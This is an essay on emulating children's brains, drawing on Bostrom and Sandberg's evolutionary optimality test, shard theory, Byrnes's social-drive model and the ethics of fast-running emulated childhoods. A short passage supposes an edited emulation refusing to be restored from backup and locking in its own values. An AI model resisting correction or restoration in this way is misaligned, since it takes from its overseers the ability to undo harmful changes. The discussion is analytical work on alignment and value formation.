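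To emulate a brain, modellers need to know how each part behaves as well as how the parts are connected. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a guide to AI safety, doubts that copying a brain will work unless researchers first understand it. A child would be harder to emulate than an adult. An adult emulation could run for an hour with almost fixed wiring, but a newborn's brain has to form synapses, prune them and insulate its fibres for years. The first human emulations, if anyone makes them, will therefore probably be of adults.

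### Why evolution has not already shortened childhood

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, propose a test for any plan to improve on the human body. If the change would be an improvement, why have humans not already evolved that way? They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge, and accept three kinds of answer:

- Conditions have changed, so a trade-off that was once right is now wrong. Storing a lot of fat made sense when food was scarce.
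- People want something that natural selection did not favour. Contraception is useful to people who want fewer children, but selection would never have produced it.
- Engineers have tools or materials that evolution lacked.

Bostrom and Sandberg apply this test to brain growth. They discuss how the energy a newborn's brain uses and the size of the birth canal limited this growth in the past. Extending maturation after birth would have eased both limits, but it was much riskier for our ancestors than it would be now. Because food is now plentiful and Caesareans are available, Bostrom and Sandberg give a "green light" to treatments that would moderately increase brain growth in the womb or slightly prolong it in infancy. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) repeats this conclusion.

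Their example supports a slightly longer development, whereas people hope emulation would allow a shorter one. A shorter childhood has to pass the test separately, and this is difficult because ancestors who matured sooner and were just as capable would have been less likely to die before having children. Selection would therefore have strongly favored a shorter childhood, so something must have prevented it.

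A brain emulation could most easily leave out the body's slow growth. If children stay small because their brains need the fuel, or because their families have little food to spare, that reason doesn't apply to software. An emulation could also skip the time needed to build a large brain out of cells, because a computer can load a finished structure.

The slow clock inside human neurons is a harder case. Researchers can already speed it up in a dish, so evolution could probably have produced faster-maturing neurons. Perhaps they used too much energy, in which case an emulation could have them, but they may also have learned less well. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar problem with sleep. Sleeping less would use more energy, which people now have enough of, but sleep has other functions that nobody fully understands, so they advise caution. The same caution applies to speeding up the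 neurons' clock relative to experience.

Selection favoured adults who left many descendants, while people raising an emulation might want it to be honest even when honesty is a disadvantage. That difference could be a reason for a longer childhood as easily as a shorter one.

### Which values are built in

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disagree about how much of human values comes from learning within a lifetime. The answer also affects what a brain emulation would need.

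CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. Suppose someone tells a joke and a friend smiles. The smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the idea of visiting the friend or telling the joke. Similar situations later bring those thoughts to mind more readily. Pope and Turner call the resulting influence on decisions a "shard", and think that human values consist of many shards, each active in particular contexts. On this view, genes can supply fairly simple rewards, and values then develop through experience.

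In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), Pope accepts that genes lay out the brain's regions and specify some circuits exactly, but thinks they put little information about behaviour into the cortex. One reason he gives for copying the way humans acquire values is that, if we don't know which features matter, repeating the process that produced them is safer than specifying the result. For example, a photograph reproduces a painting's colours more accurately than a second painter could, but the painter's copy also has brushstrokes and the smell of paint.

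The painting analogy is a good argument for giving an emulated infant a fairly ordinary childhood, because it applies even if nobody knows which parts of childhood are essential. For the same reason, it doesn't help identify which parts to leave out. Pope does not propose that AI developers replicate childhood. He thinks current training methods already resemble human learning, and that some further resemblances would be harmful. For example, people can adopt a new moral philosophy just by thinking, without any outward sign, and an emulation could do the same.

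Byrnes places more weight on specific innate drives. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he divides the brain into a learning system, mainly the cortex and some regions beneath it, and a steering system in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where genes specify the drives. The learning system starts out without concepts, so genes cannot simply attach a reward to the idea of a happy friend. He proposes that the brain solves this problem in four steps:

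1. Innate circuits respond to faces, voices and human movement, and signal that another person is present.
2. Through learning, merely thinking about a person comes to trigger the same signal.
3. The signal briefly diverts attention from the body's own sensations, so any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is probably one it attributes to the other person.
4. The steering system responds to that feeling with a reward or a punishment, depending on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy.

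Byrnes is confident about the first two steps, fairly confident about the third, and regards the particular social instincts he builds from them as speculative. No one has yet identified the neurons that would carry the signal in the first step. *Social drives 1* sorts the resulting rewards into four kinds. Two make people want their friends to be happy and to think well of them. The other two make people enjoy their enemies' suffering and want to provoke them.

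If drives like these exist, a loving home would not be enough to produce human values. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees with great affection, sometimes with violent results. He quotes an older argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky that a child's warm response to kind parents is an evolved mechanism, which an artificial mind would have only if someone built it.

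Both accounts combine innate rewards with learning throughout life, and they differ mainly in how specialised the social rewards are. Byrnes suggests starting from the assumption that upbringing hardly matters in the long run, because adults keep learning and settle into whatever suits their temperament and surroundings. The twin studies of political attitudes fit this assumption. But he notes that people from very different cultures keep different ideas of a good life and that severe deprivation does lasting harm. People might eventually outgrow their upbringing if they had unlimited time, but their time is limited.

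Critics have found gaps in both theories. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) argues that the theory describes learning much like conditioning and neglects top-down influences, which can extend a lesson beyond the situation where it was learned. For example, someone persuaded that animals can suffer may change how they eat, shop and vote without being rewarded in each setting. Others think people learn most of their values through language, from ideas that societies have refined over many generations.

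A reader of Byrnes's *Social drives 2* objected that a desire for approval can keep people enforcing a norm but cannot explain why they started, especially when breaking the norm is harmless. Byrnes replied that a social pattern may start for other reasons and then be sustained by approval. The three-year-olds who enforced arbitrary rules strengthen the objection, because nobody had rewarded them for it. They may have an innate readiness to see rules, which neither theory fully describes.

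An AI developer who wanted to use any of these ideas would have to write the drives in code. A whole-brain emulation would include them automatically, even if no one understood them, because the scan would cover the hypothalamus and brainstem. But Zanichelli and colleagues mention that researchers disagree about whether an emulation needs the whole brain or only a region such as the cortex. If Byrnes is right, leaving out the older regions would be much riskier than leaving out a bodily constraint such as the birth canal.

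### Four starting points

What an emulation could skip depends mostly on how much development is complete when it starts.

| Starting point | What it already has | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned adult | Language, memories and values | Company, and the drives that sustain its values |
| Scanned newborn | Working senses and innate drives | A growing brain, a body, carers and years of experience |
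| Simulated embryo | Genes | A womb, then everything a newborn needs |
| Adult with edited plasticity | Everything an adult has | Protection for what it has already learned |

A scanned adult doesn't need another childhood, but its values could still change after the scan. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that a learned desire lasts only while the brain's rewards keep supporting it. An emulation with a faithful cortex but crude innate drives might start with the original person's values and gradually lose them. This danger is realistic because Zanichelli and colleagues report that most current models leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust the activity of many neurons at once.

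Adults may also need other people to keep their values stable. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers whether people are kind only because they might otherwise lose others' approval. The argument for this is that people often start behaving badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The argument against it is that people also take pride in being honest when nobody could catch them lying. Byrnes tentatively concludes that such pride can survive a great imbalance of power, but only under the right conditions. An adult emulation that was far faster than anyone it knew would test this conclusion.

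An emulation of a newborn's brain would lack language, norms and attachments to particular people. Its makers could leave out infections and teething with no obvious loss, but it is less clear whether they could safely leave out hunger. If concern for others grows out of care, as Hammond and colleagues think, a baby that never needed anything would have far fewer occasions to develop it.

A simulated newborn could have legs strong enough to walk on the first day. If Kliesch is right that babies learn to act through other people because they cannot fetch things themselves, walking from birth would remove one of the main reasons to communicate. It might do little harm, though, if Zettersten and colleagues are right that early walkers are at no disadvantage. Existing evidence compares babies who start walking a few months apart, so it is a poor guide to a baby that never goes through a helpless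 stage.

Early sight and early language both have lasting effects, so an emulated infant's simulated surroundings would need to include detailed sights and responsive speech from the start.

Growing a brain from a simulated embryo would avoid the need to scan a child. In *Will young ems be created?* (2016), the blogger Peter McCluskey guesses that this would be two to five times as difficult as emulating an adult brain, because the model would have to cover many more cell types. Small errors could also build up over many rounds of cell division. Because the result would not be a copy of a particular person, researchers could only check whether it developed like a typical child, and they might not notice a fault in its social development until after years of simulated life.

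The adult emulation with edited plasticity is the most tempting case because it might learn as well as a child without needing a childhood. It fails the evolutionary test unless someone can explain why adult brains actively suppress change. One known reason is that suppression protects earlier learning, as the experiments on fear memories in mice suggest. Raising plasticity only in the circuits for hearing speech sounds might help an emulation learn a language with few other effects, but raising it throughout the prefrontal cortex could weaken habits of judgement that took decades to form.

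Software would make such editing safer in one way, because researchers could save the emulation beforehand and restore it if something went wrong. But the edited emulation might prefer its new values and refuse to be restored. An emulation could also make the opposite edit and freeze its plasticity to protect its values, which would also preserve its mistakes. Byrnes points out that code is easier to alter than a brain, so an artificial mind could permanently lock in desires that a human would have outgrown.

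### Eighteen years in a week

An emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed could in principle have a full 18-year childhood in about 6.6 calendar days.

| Speed | Time for 18 years | A one-second pause would feel like | An hour would feel like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 years | 10 seconds | 10 hours |
| 100 times | 66 days | 1 minute 40 seconds | 4 days |
| 1,000 times | 6.6 days | 17 minutes | 42 days |

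In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society of brain emulations, or "ems", that run at up to a thousand times human speed. Byrnes reaches a similar figure for AI that learns as the brain does. Computer chips switch about 10 million times as fast as neurons operate, so even a computer that was 10,000 times worse than the brain at working in parallel would run 1,000 times faster. He stresses that the real figure could be much lower or higher. A detailed emulation would probably be slower than his estimate, because it would have to calculate the biology as well as the learning. For mammal-sized brains, Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the connections between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks.

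The biologist PZ Myers ridiculed the idea of speeding up a brain in *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), because neurons depend on precise timing. Some respond to tiny differences in when signals arrive, and the strength of a synapse can depend on the order in which cells fire. This is a good objection to speeding up some parts of a brain more than others, or to connecting a fast brain to a world that runs at normal speed. But it doesn't apply if everything speeds up by the same factor, because the relative timing of the signals would stay the same.

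However, "everything" has to include other people. If a carer at normal speed took one second to answer, a child running at 1,000 times that speed would experience a 17-minute silence. No baby could learn conversation that way, so the child would have to slow down whenever it met a human. Spending just two hours of each subjective day with human carers would take about 13,000 hours over 18 subjective years, or a year and a half of calendar time, even if the rest of childhood took only six days.

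The carers and playmates would therefore have to be fast too, which in practice means they would also be emulations. A fast childhood is possible only after people have emulated a group of adults who are willing and able to raise a child. Those adults would spend 18 subjective years raising the child, so the speed would save calendar time without reducing the work of parenting.

### Compressing, copying and reordering experience

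Running faster leaves the child's experience unchanged. Giving the child less experience, or arranging it differently, is a separate and riskier step.

The simplest way to compress a childhood would be to leave out time that seems empty. If children sleep for ten hours a day on average, removing sleep would shorten 18 years to ten and a half. But Bostrom and colleagues use sleep as their example of a function that people do not understand well enough to remove. Boredom, repetition and unsupervised play may look just as wasteful. Nobody has tested whether a shorter, more concentrated childhood would be enough.

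Byrnes suggests replacing much of the time spent with people with videos of them, which can run at any speed. He bases this partly on anthropological evidence that adults in most societies teach children little directly. Older children learn a great deal by watching, but videos are less likely to work for babies, who learn to speak partly from the responses they get. Byrnes himself does not think interaction can be left out entirely.

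Copying adults would reduce the number of childhoods needed, so childhood would not have to be shortened. The publisher's description of Hanson's *The Age of Em* suggests training one em to do a job and then copying it a million times. An 18-year childhood shared among a million adults would amount to less than ten minutes per adult. According to McCluskey, the book contains little about children, presumably because clear predictions about them don't seem possible. An economy that could copy trained adults would also have little commercial need for more childhoods.

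Copying an emulation would also copy any faults in its upbringing. Human parents make different mistakes, and their children grow up to disagree with and correct one another. A million adults with the same upbringing would have the same blind spots, so their agreement wouldn't be evidence that they were right.

A single child could also be split into copies that have different experiences and are later merged. Byrnes describes ten copies of an AI talking to ten people for an hour, after which a program merges the changes in their connections. He thinks this might teach almost as much as ten conversations in a row. If this method worked throughout childhood, it would cut the year and a half with human carers to about 55 days. But facts from separate conversations are easier to combine than relationships. Ten copies that had each spent a year growing attached to a different mother would be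 ten different children, and it is unclear what merging them would mean.

Reordering is the most dangerous of the three for the early years, because some abilities depend on others and some sensitive periods close. Even having an experience earlier does not always help, as the speech perception of premature babies shows. The order probably matters less for what children learn at school, and immigrants can learn a second set of local customs long after the first.

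### Raising an emulated child

Mapping a brain's connections currently involves slicing it up, so the original does not survive. An adult could consent to this, perhaps when already dying, but a child could not. McCluskey expects almost every country to treat scanning a healthy person as murder. Children whose bodies were frozen after death might be scanned with their parents' consent, but in 2016 he could find only one person under 21 preserved by Alcor, which stores bodies this way.

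Simulated embryos avoid the killing but might suffer themselves. McCluskey notes that researchers could make large numbers of them and test many hypotheses until one model worked. If emulated brains can be conscious, any failed model that ran long enough to feel something might have been a suffering baby. Byrnes thinks AI built on the brain's principles would be conscious even if its makers tried to prevent it. Others disagree, but an emulation would resemble a human child more closely than any other software, and its makers would have little basis for ruling out suffering.

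Companies would have reasons to want children who grow up as emulations. McCluskey argues that they would adapt better to that life than people scanned as adults, and would be more productive. In one scenario, companies operate where the law is weak and scan disadvantaged children. He expects little coercion, because employers would want highly competent workers, and compares the likely result to an arranged marriage. This is too reassuring, because a company that controlled a child's entire upbringing could raise the child to want the work, and would then not need to use coercion.

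That control could go much further than any parent's. Byrnes suggests that developers choose which people an AI admires, by directly adjusting its feelings about them, so that it adopts those people's values. He also proposes leaving out the drives behind spite and picking fights. These may be reasonable precautions for an artificial mind that might become very powerful. But an emulated child whose admiration was set this way could not reject its parents' heroes, and rejecting them is part of how people form their own values. Removing spite is easier to defend, but Byrnes expects changes to social instincts to have side effects, which the child would have to live with.

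Running an emulated child faster makes neglect worse. At 1,000 times normal speed, a fault that cut the child off from its carers on a Friday evening would leave it alone for more than six years by Monday morning. Inspectors who visited once a month would see the child about once every 80 years of its life. Any protection would have to run at the child's speed, and someone would have to be able to slow the child down in an emergency.

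Emulated children would also be ideal subjects for research. Scientists could start two identical infants from the same scan, withhold language or affection from one of them for exactly six months, and compare the adults a few days later. This would answer questions about sensitive periods that studies of orphans cannot. It would also deliberately do to a child what the Romanian institutions did through neglect. The Bucharest trial was defensible because it gave some children better care than they would otherwise have had, whereas this experiment would give one child worse care.
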